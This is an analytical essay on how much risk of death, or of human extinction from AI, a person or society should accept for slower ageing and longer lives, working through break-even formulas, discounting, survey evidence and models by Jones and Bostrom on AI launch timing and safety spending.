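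The first of those sums, $334,000, gives a rough check on the table. Scott and colleagues use an average value of a statistical life (VSL) of $11.5 million for adults of working age. The sum is 2.9 percent of that, so a year of slower ageing is worth about as much to her as avoiding a 2.9 percent risk of death. The equal-years figure is lower, at 2.4 percent, as one would expect, because slower ageing also makes the remaining years healthier. For a year of life with no improvement in health, she would pay between $199,000 and $232,000, or about 2 percent of the VSL.

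One extra year of life from slower ageing would be worth about $38 trillion in total to Americans, including $7.9 trillion for those not yet born, and ten extra years would be worth $367 trillion. An earlier study cited in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, a review from September 2026, estimated that slowing the rise of mortality with age by a fifth would be worth $7.1 trillion over fifty years. The review describes the two estimates as 270-fold apart. That figure seems to come from dividing the $7.1 trillion by fifty and comparing the result with the whole $38 trillion, though both are totals. The totals still differ about fivefold, and they value different amounts of slowing.

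### Could anyone deliver these years?

No trial has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people. Metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, has attracted the most hope. Scott and colleagues estimated its effects from a study of 41,204 diabetic men, averaging 75 years old, in which those on metformin developed dementia, cancer and heart disease less often. If the drug caused the difference and works equally well in everyone, starting it at 75 would add about three years to life expectancy at birth and 4.3 years to life expectancy at age 80. Both assumptions are doubtful, and in 2021 scientists were still waiting for a large trial, TAME, to test them.

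Five years later, researchers are still choosing which drugs to test. *Aging rate indicators* suggests giving healthy middle-aged adults one of three drugs for a year: metformin, an SGLT2 inhibitor such as canagliflozin (another kind of diabetes drug), or a low dose of rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system and lengthens the lives of mice. If only one drug changed people's blood chemistry the way life-extending drugs do in mice, it would go into a longer trial, perhaps alongside one in marmosets or dogs. Rapamycin has already had one small trial of this sort, called PEARL and published in 2025. Just over a hundred healthy people completed 48 weeks on weekly rapamycin or a placebo, and the drug made no clear difference to the main outcome, the fat around their organs.

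The leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in August 2026 that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for software that predicts protein shapes, said in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so. They argue that an AI better than the best scientists at designing experiments, analysing the results and choosing the next experiment could do decades of biology in a few years.

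Venki Ramakrishnan, a structural biologist and Nobel laureate, is much more doubtful about ageing than Amodei or Hassabis, though he wasn't responding to them. In his book *Why We Die* (2024), he describes ageing as many linked kinds of damage and criticises the anti-ageing industry for promising far more than the evidence supports. He doesn't think any law of nature forbids much longer lives. Jay Olshansky, who studies the demography of ageing, and three colleagues reached a similar view from death records in 2024. They found that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries have slowed since 1990, and they think it unlikely that more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men will reach 100 this century unless medicine finds a way to slow ageing itself.

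Neither objection rules out what Amodei and Hassabis predict, since both allow for a breakthrough in the biology of ageing, and past death rates can't show whether one will come. The harder problem for the optimists is how long it takes to test a drug. An AI might find a promising one in a week, but showing that it adds ten years to human life means waiting to see when people die. Researchers are looking for indicators in the blood that could shorten that wait. If these indicators reliably predicted how long people would live, a one-year trial could replace a thirty-year one, but if they didn't, regulators could approve a drug that improves blood test results without lengthening anyone's life.

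Even if Amodei is right about disease, his prediction doesn't support a prize of 1,400 years. Ashwin and colleagues estimate that ending all the diseases of ageing would add about 17 years, which would justify a risk of death of at most 30 percent under the equal-years formula. The 97 percent figure applies only if medicine stops ageing altogether, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

A person who accepts the gamble may therefore survive and still not get the prize. If q is the probability that a survivor gets it, her expected years after surviving are L0 + q × (L1 − L0), which replaces L1 in the formula. For a 17-year prize, q has to be at least 12 percent to justify a 5 percent risk of death. For halted ageing, a q of 1 percent justifies a 25 percent risk, and a 5 percent risk needs a q of only about 1 in 650. Few sceptics could be confident that the chance is lower. If it seems absurd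 to accept a 1 in 20 chance of dying today for a 1 in 650 chance of living for centuries, that is a reason to doubt that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the next one.

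## Is it rational to refuse a 5 percent risk of death for an unageing life?

Imagine a pill that kills one taker in twenty immediately and stops ageing in the rest. Survivors keep the death rate of a healthy woman in her early twenties, and so live about 1,400 years on average. By the equal-years formula, a forty-year-old with forty years left should accept any risk below 97 percent. The formula therefore makes a 5 percent risk an easy choice for her, yet many people would hesitate and some would refuse.

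The economist Bryan Caplan (2018) offered readers of the blog Econlib a harsher hypothetical than the pill, a fair coin flip between healthy immortality and instant death. Half of an infinite prize is still infinite, so the flip looks far better than the rest of an ordinary life. Caplan still suspected that almost nobody would take it, and he shuddered at the idea himself. In a 2008 post on the same blog, he had asked what chance of living forever would be enough. He couldn't easily accept less than one in three, and was unenthusiastic even about one in two.

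His readers were more willing than he expected. A 25-year-old said she would flip the coin "pretty easily", and another reader would have taken a one in twenty chance of immortality. The economist David Henderson said he would flip at 90, or maybe at 85. But plenty refused, and in 2008 a reader in his early twenties thought he would struggle to accept more than a 5 percent risk of death. Readers of an economics blog aren't typical, and they risked nothing by commenting, so the replies are more useful for the reasons they give than as a poll.

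### What is an endless life worth?

Several readers pointed out that an endless life can have a finite value. Suppose each year counts 3 percent less than the one before it. Then the whole of eternity is worth 1 + 0.97 + 0.97² and so on, which adds up to about 33 years like the present one. More generally, for someone with a constant mortality hazard, the discounted value of life is

1 ÷ (hazard + discount rate)

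Bostrom uses this formula, with 3 percent as his middle discount rate. Forty years of remaining life correspond to a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, so they are worth 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years. Caplan's immortality is worth 33.3 years, so a coin toss for it is worth 16.7. A person who discounts at 3 percent should therefore refuse the coin. One of Caplan's readers, who discounts at 6 percent, calculated that anyone with twelve or more years left should refuse.

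The 5 percent pill is much harder to refuse on these grounds. An unageing life with a hazard of 1 in 1,400 is worth 32.6 discounted years, compared with 18.2 without the pill, so the break-even risk is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44 percent.

That figure is probably too high for a healthy forty-year-old, because it is based on a 2.5 percent chance of dying next year. The real chance for an American of that age is around a tenth of that, and most of the deaths that the pill would prevent are decades away, so discounting reduces their weight. If she were certain to live exactly forty more years, those years would be worth 23.3 discounted years and her break-even risk would be 28 percent. With the same forty years, the break-even risk falls to 5 percent at a discount rate of about 7 percent, which makes a year of life two decades from now count only a quarter as much as this year.

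People disagree about whether anyone should discount her own future at all. One of Caplan's readers argued that people are impatient largely because they may not live to enjoy what they put off, and an unageing person has much less reason to worry about that. Bostrom leaves this motive out of his discount rate because the hazard already accounts for it, so the rate reflects only how much less people care about a year because it comes later. At 3 percent, a forty-year-old's life at 63 matters half as much to her as her life now, and many people would call that shortsighted when they reached 63.

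A better defence of discounting appeals to personal identity. A reader of the 2008 post wondered whether someone who had lived for an enormous time, and had lost her old values and all memory of her old life, would still be the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person may reasonably care less about her future self when fewer memories, aims and traits connect them. This is a good reason to care less about the year 2900 but a weaker reason to care less about one's sixties, and the case for refusing the pill depends on heavy discounting within the next few decades.

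### Does each extra year count for less?

Even without discounting by date, ten more years could mean more to someone who would otherwise live thirty years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom models this with a gamma of 0.26, where gamma measures how fast the value of extra years falls. Utility is then proportional to years of life raised to the power 0.74. Since 1,400 years is 35 times 40, the break-even risk is

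1 − (1/35)^0.74 ≈ 93 percent

Bostrom takes his gamma from studies that asked people to choose between lives of different lengths. Most of their estimates lie between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives break-even risks of 95 to 90 percent. The break-even risk would fall to 5 percent only if gamma were about 0.99. Someone with a gamma that high would turn down a doubling of her remaining life if it carried even a 2 percent risk of death.

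These estimates may still be too low for lifespans far outside anyone's experience. Bostrom says that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, though on his curve a person should accept a 40 percent risk of death for that prize. The survey *Professionals’ Treatment Preferences in the Prodromal Phase of Parkinson’s Disease* found a much steeper fall in the risk accepted for each further year. For high-risk patients, respondents accepted an extra 1.4 percentage points of risk of severe side effects for each year's delay in diagnosis during the first five years, 0.6 points for each of the next five, and only 0.2 points for each year between the tenth and the twentieth. If the value of extra years of life fell that fast, an unageing life would be worth hardly more than an ordinary one. But respondents were choosing for patients who might well die of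 something else before the later years, so we can infer little from their answers about a person who won't age.

### Is it just fear of loss?

Caplan's readers often blamed such refusals on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A common estimate is that losses weigh about twice as much. The woman with the pill would then give double weight to the years she could lose, and take the risk only if the possible gain still outweighed them.

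The table shows her break-even risk as the reasons for caution accumulate. In the middle column, her risk of dying is the same every year, as Bostrom assumes, and in the last column she has exactly forty more years.

| What she takes into account | Same yearly risk of death | Exactly forty years left |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 97% |
| Falling value of extra years (gamma 0.26) | 93% | 93% |
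| Discounting at 3 percent | 44% | 28% |
| Discounting and falling value | 35% | 22% |
| Discounting, falling value and losses counted double | 21% | 12% |

Even with all three, she should take the pill at a 5 percent risk.

Loss aversion also looks more like an error than the other two. If she grew up expecting to live 1,400 years, she would see refusing the pill as a loss of 1,360 years, and the same double weighting would push her towards taking it. Her options are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why her starting expectation should determine which one she chooses.

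One reader suggested checking for this kind of error by imagining that tails took a year off your life instead of killing you. He would flip that coin, and perhaps one that took off five years. The pill with a 5 percent risk of death takes an average of two years off a forty-year-old's life. If she would gladly give up her last two years for certain in exchange for not ageing, but refuses the pill, she is put off by the gamble itself. That isn't always irrational, since dying at forty would cut short everything she had started, while losing two years at eighty wouldn't. But the difference would have to be very large to outweigh centuries of healthy life.

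Distrust is a more respectable version of the same instinct. Another reader thought that people learn to refuse wonderful offers with a high chance of death because such offers are usually lies or misunderstandings. That sound habit can justify refusing a pill offered in real life. If every year of life counts equally, a 1 in 650 chance that the pill works is enough to justify taking it. With a 3 percent discount rate, the chance must be at least 7 percent, or 13 percent if she would otherwise live exactly forty more years. A pill from a stranger in the street is very unlikely to meet either standard. If she is certain that the pill works, as the thought experiment stipulates, she no longer has this reason to refuse, though she may still be inclined to out of habit.

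### Is a life complete at seventy?

Some people hold that about seventy years make a full life and that further years add nothing important. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It differs from the view that everyone deserves a fair share of years, because a fair share would grow if living to 500 became normal, while a full life would still be about seventy years.

On this view, the pill can help a forty-year-old only by making her more likely to reach seventy. Suppose she would live 28 of the next thirty years on average without it, a little more than a typical American, and 29.7 with it. Her break-even risk is 1 − 28/29.7, or 5.7 percent. If she is unusually healthy and could expect 29 years anyway, it is about 2 percent, so she should refuse a pill with a 5 percent risk. This is the only common reason for refusing that can be enough on its own.

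This argument works only if years after seventy count for almost nothing. An unageing life has so many of them that if each counts for a hundredth of an earlier year, the highest risk worth taking rises from 5.7 percent to 35 percent. If each counts for a tenth, it rises to 82 percent.

The strict view also implies that a healthy woman of 71 would lose nothing by dying tonight, which few people believe about their own mothers. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports the opposite extreme, held by the bioethicist John Harris. He argues that saving a life is the same as delaying a death, so a duty to save lives is a duty to extend them without limit. Even if we reject that duty, the strict view has a problem, because a doctor who cures a 75-year-old of pneumonia has plainly done her some good.

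Bostrom argues that the full-cup view confuses old age with the illness, weakness and loneliness that usually come with it. Evidence from people who already live with these conditions partly supports him. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients over eighty would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live. But many very old people feel they have had enough. In *The (Un)Willingness to Keep Living at Very Advanced Ages* (2021), Ribeiro, Araujo and colleagues asked 121 people with an average age of 101 whether they wanted to live longer. About 31 percent did, another 31 percent did not, and the rest gave no clear answer. Reasons for not wanting to live longer included feeling useless, disconnected from others, or without a sense of meaning.

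The pill would preserve a healthier body than a centenarian's, which should remove some of these reasons, but an unageing woman could still feel useless or cut off. Whether she wanted to live for centuries would depend on whether she had work, friends and something to look forward to, so the answers centenarians give today are a poor guide to what she would want.

### Boredom and funerals

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay that an endless life would become unbearably dull. In his example, a woman who has been 42 for three centuries has run out of things she wants to do. He argued that if a person's character stays much the same, she eventually exhausts the desires that make her want to go on, and if it changes too much, she has no reason to care about the person she will become.

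Both halves of the dilemma have critics, whom Matthew Jernberg discusses in *Mortality Matters*, a podcast on the philosophy of death. John Martin Fischer, another philosopher, holds that some pleasures are repeatable, since someone who enjoys music or good company today can enjoy it again next month. Jernberg agrees that repetition can't exhaust what is valuable in itself, but he thinks an immortal would miss many goods that mortals have. He also rejects Williams's requirement that a future self be recognisably like the present one, because he thinks it reflects a prejudice against change. A ten-year-old would hardly recognise her tastes at fifty, but she still has reason to want to reach fifty.

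Boredom matters less to the gamble than to the philosophy of immortality. Suppose Williams is right, and the woman with the pill becomes so bored after a hundred years that nothing later has any value for her. If the years before then count equally, her break-even risk of death is still 59 percent. It would fall to 5 percent only if she became that bored less than three years after she would otherwise have died.

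A person who couldn't die at all would have more to fear. One reader of Caplan's post imagined being the last human alive in a wasteland, and another suggested that an indestructible person might end up trapped inside a star. The economist Scott Sumner said he would flip the coin if he could still choose to die later. The risk of endless misery is a good reason to refuse Caplan's immortality, taken literally, since that misery could outweigh any number of good centuries. This reason doesn't apply to a pill that only stops ageing, because people who take it can still die.

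Steve Horwitz, also an economist, raised the objection that many people feel most strongly. Immortality would mean attending a great many funerals, and he wasn't sure he wanted to outlive his family and friends. The writer Gwern replied with the example of eleven people who love one another. If nobody flips, all eleven eventually die, and each attends five funerals on average, because on average half of the others die first. If everyone flips, about half die at once, and a survivor also attends five funerals on average. Gwern argued that flipping therefore leads to far fewer deaths without more funerals for the survivors.

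Gwern's case is slightly stronger than he made it, because people who lose the flip attend no funerals, so the average is two and a half per person. But he assumed that everyone gets to flip, and Horwitz was worried about being the only immortal. If one member of the circle takes the pill with a 5 percent risk of death and the others never do, she will probably attend all ten funerals instead of five. If all eleven take it, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one of them dies that day. They would still lose each other eventually, but mostly after centuries rather than decades.

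Bereavement is therefore a good reason for someone to refuse to be the only person to take the pill, but it justifies refusing only if it would spoil nearly all of her extra years. It is a much weaker reason if her family and friends can take the pill too.

Her death would also cause grief, which was Caplan's main reason for refusing in 2008. He argued that the people he cared about would suffer far more from his sudden death than they would gain from his immortality. With a 5 percent risk and the 3 percent discount rate, she should refuse only if the harm her death would do to others matters to her at least seven times as much as losing the rest of her own life, or fourteen times if she faces the same risk of death every year. A single mother of a baby might well feel that way, but someone with grown children probably wouldn't, especially as they will mourn her one day even if she refuses.

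### Do people want to live that long?

All these calculations assume that a person wants the prize, and surveys suggest that many people don't. Barnett and Helphrey (2021) asked about 900 American adults whether they would take a pill "that enabled you to live forever at your current age", with no mention of a risk of death. Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill* reports that 33 percent said yes, 42 percent said no and 25 percent were unsure. The sample was far from representative. According to *Who Wants to Live Forever?*, an article on the advocacy site lifespan.io, the young adults were psychology students and the oldest group had only 46 people. Willingness didn't differ between age groups, which isn't surprising, since the pill would have kept the oldest respondents at 85 or more.

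How many people say they want a very long life depends heavily on whether the question promises them lasting health. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 people whether they would like to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When the question promised youth in either body or mind, but not both, about 65 percent chose 85. When it promised both, about 80 percent chose 120 or more, and 42 percent chose an unlimited life. The effect was smaller in a repeat of the study with 1,500 other people, where 74 percent wanted to reach 120 with guaranteed health and 57 percent without it. Some people who say they don't want a long life evidently assume they would spend the extra years in old age.

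Most surveys of how long people want to live don't specify good health, and the answers are modest. For *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 8,750 adults, "If you had a choice, what age would you want to live until?" The average answer was 91, 13 years above life expectancy at birth, and 29 percent wanted to reach 100. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* reports that 1,500 people surveyed online in Japan in 2018 wanted to live to 77.1 on average, which was below life expectancy for both sexes.

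In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of respondents said they wouldn't want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120, though 68 percent thought most other people would. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension* describes a YouGov survey in which about 19 percent wanted to live forever, 42 percent wanted to live longer than a normal lifespan but not forever, and 23 percent wanted no more than a normal lifespan.

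The closest match to the 5 percent pill is a survey that National Geographic commissioned in 2026. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that 61 percent of 1,000 adults would pause their biological age. But only a third would give up alcohol for ten more healthy years, and nearly a fifth would give up nothing. By the equal-years formula, ten extra years are worth a 20 percent risk of death to someone with forty years left. These people probably value extra years far less than the formula implies, and they probably didn't take the question seriously either, since the offer was hypothetical.

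A person who would turn down a free, safe pill has a break-even risk of zero, so she is consistent in refusing one with a 5 percent risk of death. She may be wrong about what an unageing life would be like, but she isn't miscalculating a risk. People who badly want the safe pill but refuse the dangerous one have more to justify. None of these surveys included both questions, so nobody knows how many such people there are.

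### Taking the pill later

The strongest reason for a young person to refuse the pill today is that she may be able to take it later. Caplan's 25-year-old reader said she would delay her flip if she could, and would flip now only because she thought it was her one chance.

Suppose the pill stays on offer, the risk remains 5 percent, and it restores youth at whatever age she takes it. Write V for the discounted value of an unageing life, r for the discount rate and p for the risk of death. Taking the pill now is worth (1 − p) × V. If she waits a year, she gets one more year of her present life before she has to face the risk. In return, she may die during the year, and her long life begins a year later, which together cost her (hazard + r) × (1 − p) × V. She should wait as long as the year is worth more than that, so she waits while

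hazard < 1 ÷ ((1 − p) × V) − r

Without discounting, V is 1,400, and the limit is 1 ÷ (0.95 × 1,400), or 0.075 percent a year. Healthy people in rich countries face about that risk of death in their early twenties, so she should take the pill in her twenties. At a 3 percent discount rate, V is 32.6 and the limit is 0.23 percent. Americans reach that risk at about forty, with men reaching it a few years earlier and women a few years later. In Japan, where far fewer people die in middle age, people reach it roughly a decade later.

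Discounting makes a delayed danger count for less. At a 3 percent discount rate, putting off a 5 percent risk for a year is worth as much as reducing it by 3 percent of 5 percent, or 0.15 percentage points. That accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two limits.

But a thirty-year-old American who discounts at 3 percent gains only the equivalent of about seven weeks of life by waiting until forty. At sixty, when the hazard is about 1 percent, she loses nearly three months with each further year of delay. The gain from waiting also disappears if she would enjoy a year in a restored young body just 5 percent more than a year of her present life. The limit then falls back to 0.08 percent, and she should have taken the pill in her twenties.

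If the pill became safer every year, she would have more reason to wait. For a sixty-year-old, the risk would have to fall by about three quarters of a percentage point a year to make up for the delay. Bostrom uses a similar model to ask how long to wait while AI becomes safer.

The same rule helps explain David Henderson's answer to Caplan's coin flip, which carries a 50 percent risk of death. At a 3 percent discount rate, the rule favors flipping once a person's annual risk of death reaches 3 percent, which happens to Americans in their mid-seventies. Henderson would wait another ten years or more, so he is more cautious than the rule, but he is right that the coin is a better bet for an old man than for a young one.

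Waiting is rational only for someone who will eventually take the pill. Bostrom compares people who keep delaying to a swimmer who decides to go in and then balks at the cold water. Each time, the discomfort is immediate and the benefit comes later, so "not yet" always seems reasonable. A woman who plans to take the pill at forty could say the same at forty-one and at fifty. About 40 percent of forty-year-old Americans die before eighty, so if she puts it off until then, she will have run roughly that risk of death to avoid a 5 percent one.

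## How much extinction risk do published models accept for longer lives?

Several writers have asked how much risk of human extinction a prize could justify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the simplest version in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). His "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he says it might be as high as 0.02. At 0.02, the break-even formula values a world with the answers at about 102, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the world without the answers is 100.

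Some readers mistook Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2 percent for a forecast. Someone with that parameter would refuse any gamble they believed carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, however likely they thought AI was to go well. Aaronson then gave a forecast too, putting the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent. The two figures happen to match, so on that basis alone the gamble would barely be worth taking.

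But he also thought the same race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he put the risk of some existential catastrophe this century well above 2 percent even before AI. If AI is as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, it adds no net risk, and almost any prize would justify it. That may be why he favoured going ahead, with extreme caution. He doesn't derive the 2 percent from anything, and his prize is knowledge. Economists have tried to calculate the acceptable risk when the prize is wealth and longer lives.

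### Wealth alone justifies little risk

Jones has two models of the choice. In the simpler one, society can run an AI that makes everyone 10 percent richer each year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the figure that set the height of the earlier utility curves, so a 1 percent risk of death is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. The 10 percent gain is therefore worth the risk at first. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten.

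The best time to stop the AI depends almost entirely on gamma. With a gamma of 1, society should run it for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. With a gamma of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk is about 4 percent. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2 percent a year, the risk costs 12 percent of consumption from the start, and society should not switch it on even with a gamma of 1.

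This version leaves out the growth that would happen without AI. Bostrom mentions an extension by Houlden (2024) that adds this growth, along with the possibility of making AI safer by pausing or investing. Suppose incomes would rise by 2 percent a year without AI and the planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare, discounts the future at 3 percent. With a gamma of 1, the planner should then stop the AI after about 13 years instead of 40, at a total risk of about 12 percent. With a gamma of 2, the planner should never start it. The planner accepts less risk because people would have become richer without AI, so AI adds less and extinction destroys more.

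### Why longer lives count for more

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the beginning and treats AI as a single gamble. With probability d everyone dies at once, and otherwise the economy grows faster and people may live longer. The planner should adopt AI if

(1 − d) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

The highest acceptable d is therefore 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI), which is the break-even formula applied to humanity instead of one person. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and everyone has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and in the optimistic version the yearly risk of death falls to 0.5 percent.

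The first and last columns of figures in this table are Jones's results. The middle column comes from his formula, assuming ordinary growth and counting only the health gain.

| Gamma | Faster growth only | Halved mortality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

Gamma greatly affects the value of growth but barely changes the value of health. Even immediate, infinite wealth would raise the first column to only 7.1 percent for a gamma of 2 and 2.6 percent for a gamma of 3. The same ceiling limits the risk of death one person should accept for money.

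In the model, extra money can offset only a few percentage points of extinction risk. Longer life has no such ceiling because lower mortality is, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both change the probability of being alive next year. If an AI lowered everybody's yearly risk of death from disease by half a percentage point and added half a point of extinction risk, each person would be as likely to survive the year as before.

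The 25 percent can be derived from the discount and death rates. Jones's planner discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and loses another 1 percent to deaths. A stream of life that shrinks by 2 percent a year adds up to 50 years. If mortality halves, the stream shrinks by 1.5 percent a year and adds up to 66.7 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 50/66.7, or 25 percent, and the extra wealth adds a few points.

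### Caring more about the future

Giving more weight to future generations usually makes extinction look worse, because extinction would prevent everything that might have come later. Jones finds this when AI brings only wealth. When he lowers the discount rate net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the risk worth taking for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with a gamma of 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent with a gamma of 3.

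When AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30 percent to 91 percent. After the change, the stream of future life shrinks by 0.55 percent a year without AI and 0.05 percent a year with it. That stream is therefore worth about 182 years without AI and 2,000 years with it, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 182/2,000, or 91 percent.

This result depends on counting people who don't exist yet. The discount rate can be negative only because births add people faster than the planner discounts them. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. The planner takes a 91 percent risk mostly to create an enormous number of extra people. If the planner counted only people alive now and didn't discount their futures, the same formula with a gamma of 2 would give a risk of about 52 percent.

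Jones anticipates the complaint about population growth by imagining a world where a fixed number of people are born each year and live equally good lives of a fixed length. Doubling that length doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who adds up their welfare should accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent for it. But this assumes that the world has room for twice as many people. If food, land or choice kept the population the same size, longer lives would mean fewer births. The planner would then gain nothing from longer lives as such, and should accept no extinction risk for them. The large figures are therefore easier to defend as a statement about what living people would gain than as one about the long-term future.

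### How large does the health gain have to be?

Halving mortality in Jones's model adds a century to life expectancy, far more than curing any single disease would. If AI raised life expectancy by three years, roughly the gain from ending cancer, the acceptable risk with a gamma of 2 would rise only from 4.9 to about 6.3 percent. If it added 17 years, the estimated gain from ending all the diseases of ageing, the acceptable risk would be about 12 percent. A 5 or 10 percent risk would then be acceptable, but the limit would still be well below the 29 percent in the table.

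The acceptable risk also depends on when AI halves mortality and how likely it is to do so. If mortality did not halve until twenty years after AI arrived, the acceptable risk would fall from 29 percent to about 23 percent. If AI might never halve it, a planner facing a 10 percent risk of extinction would need to believe there was at least a one in six chance that it would. For a 5 percent risk, the health gain hardly has to be likely, because the gain in wealth nearly justifies the risk by itself. With a gamma of 3, though, the planner would need about a one in ten chance even for that risk.

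Jones says the models are meant to show what the answer depends on, and he gives no sharp answer on whether society should shut AI down. He also notes that they omit delay and spending on safety, and that they treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10 percent of the population, which many people would reject.

### Paying to make the gamble safer

A planner willing to accept a risk of up to 29 percent still shouldn't accept a 10 percent risk if a reasonable amount of money would reduce it to 7 percent. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up roughly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If avoiding one expected death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk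 of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 or 6 percent of income a year, if the money could remove the whole risk.

In the March 2025 draft of the paper, Jones assumes that people care only about themselves, that a 1 percent extinction risk arrives in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk every year for the ten years, or 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the average is above 8 percent.

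These figures look about ten times too generous. On his assumptions, the first year's worth of GDP would cost $85,000 a person and cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per expected death. The draft seems to count the cost of ten years of spending as that of a single year. Counting all ten years, the right answer is 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk.

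Those are the median answers in the two latest surveys of AI researchers, although the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Anyone who accepts such estimates can therefore still accept Jones's conclusion that society should spend much more on safety. That spending would cut a 10 percent risk to about 6.7 percent. But the assumption about how much the spending would reduce the risk is a guess, and if safety research were much less effective, it could be right to spend almost nothing.

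### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom prefers to compare the gamble to risky surgery rather than Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day even if nobody takes it. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease and is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health.

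The comparison to surgery exaggerates the urgency. In Bostrom's own model, the average person has forty more years to live, and a patient with that long left can usually wait for a better surgeon. Surgeons also know roughly how many of their patients die because they have done the operation before, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence.

The simplest version of the model, in which humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does, gives the 97 percent figure for an unageing life of about 1,400 years. It also allows for life after the launch to be better. If life is twice as good, the break-even risk is 50 percent even if nobody lives longer, and 67 percent if people have sixty years left instead of forty. Bostrom assumes here that quality of life has no ceiling, an assumption Jones drops for wealth. Someone who thinks most of the improvement would come from being richer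 should use a much smaller figure than "twice as good".

Bostrom calculates all this from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Critics have replied that people's own interests include the survival of their children and of humanity, so a model that counts only their years of life leaves out much of what they care about. Bostrom suspects that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the young have parents and grandparents who would benefit from an early launch. A wish for humanity to continue wouldn't cancel out, and anyone who has it should accept less risk than his figures imply.

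### How long to wait

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, since people could also launch later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom's timing model has the average person dying at a rate of 2.5 percent a year before the launch and 0.07 percent a year after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe at launch shrinks by a constant percentage each year as safety research advances. Waiting a year reduces that risk, but some people die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived for centuries. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

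(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

where m0 and m1 are the death rates before and after, and r is the speed at which the risk shrinks. If the risk halves every year, r is 0.69, and people should launch once it falls to about 3.4 percent. If it falls by a tenth every year, r is 0.105, and they should launch at about 18.6 percent. It seems odd to accept more danger when safety research is slower, but slow research means that another year of waiting buys little safety and costs just as many lives.

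The table shows the best delay by this formula, without discounting, for different starting risks.

| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 10% | none | none | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

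The longest delays come when the danger is great and research progress is steady but moderate. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves too little if progress is very slow.

With a 3 percent discount rate, the centuries after a successful launch count for less, so the delays get longer. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. The largest change is for a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, where the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years. Those last two numbers come from the same formula with a small change in how much people care about the distant future, so neither deserves much trust.

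A better prize shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent, the risk halves every year, and life after a successful launch is infinitely good. Even then, people should wait until the risk falls to about 7.4 percent, because anyone who will eventually get the prize loses little by waiting a few months for better odds. So a 97 percent break-even risk in the now-or-never version doesn't mean people should accept even a 10 percent risk when they can wait.

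### The case for a short pause at the end

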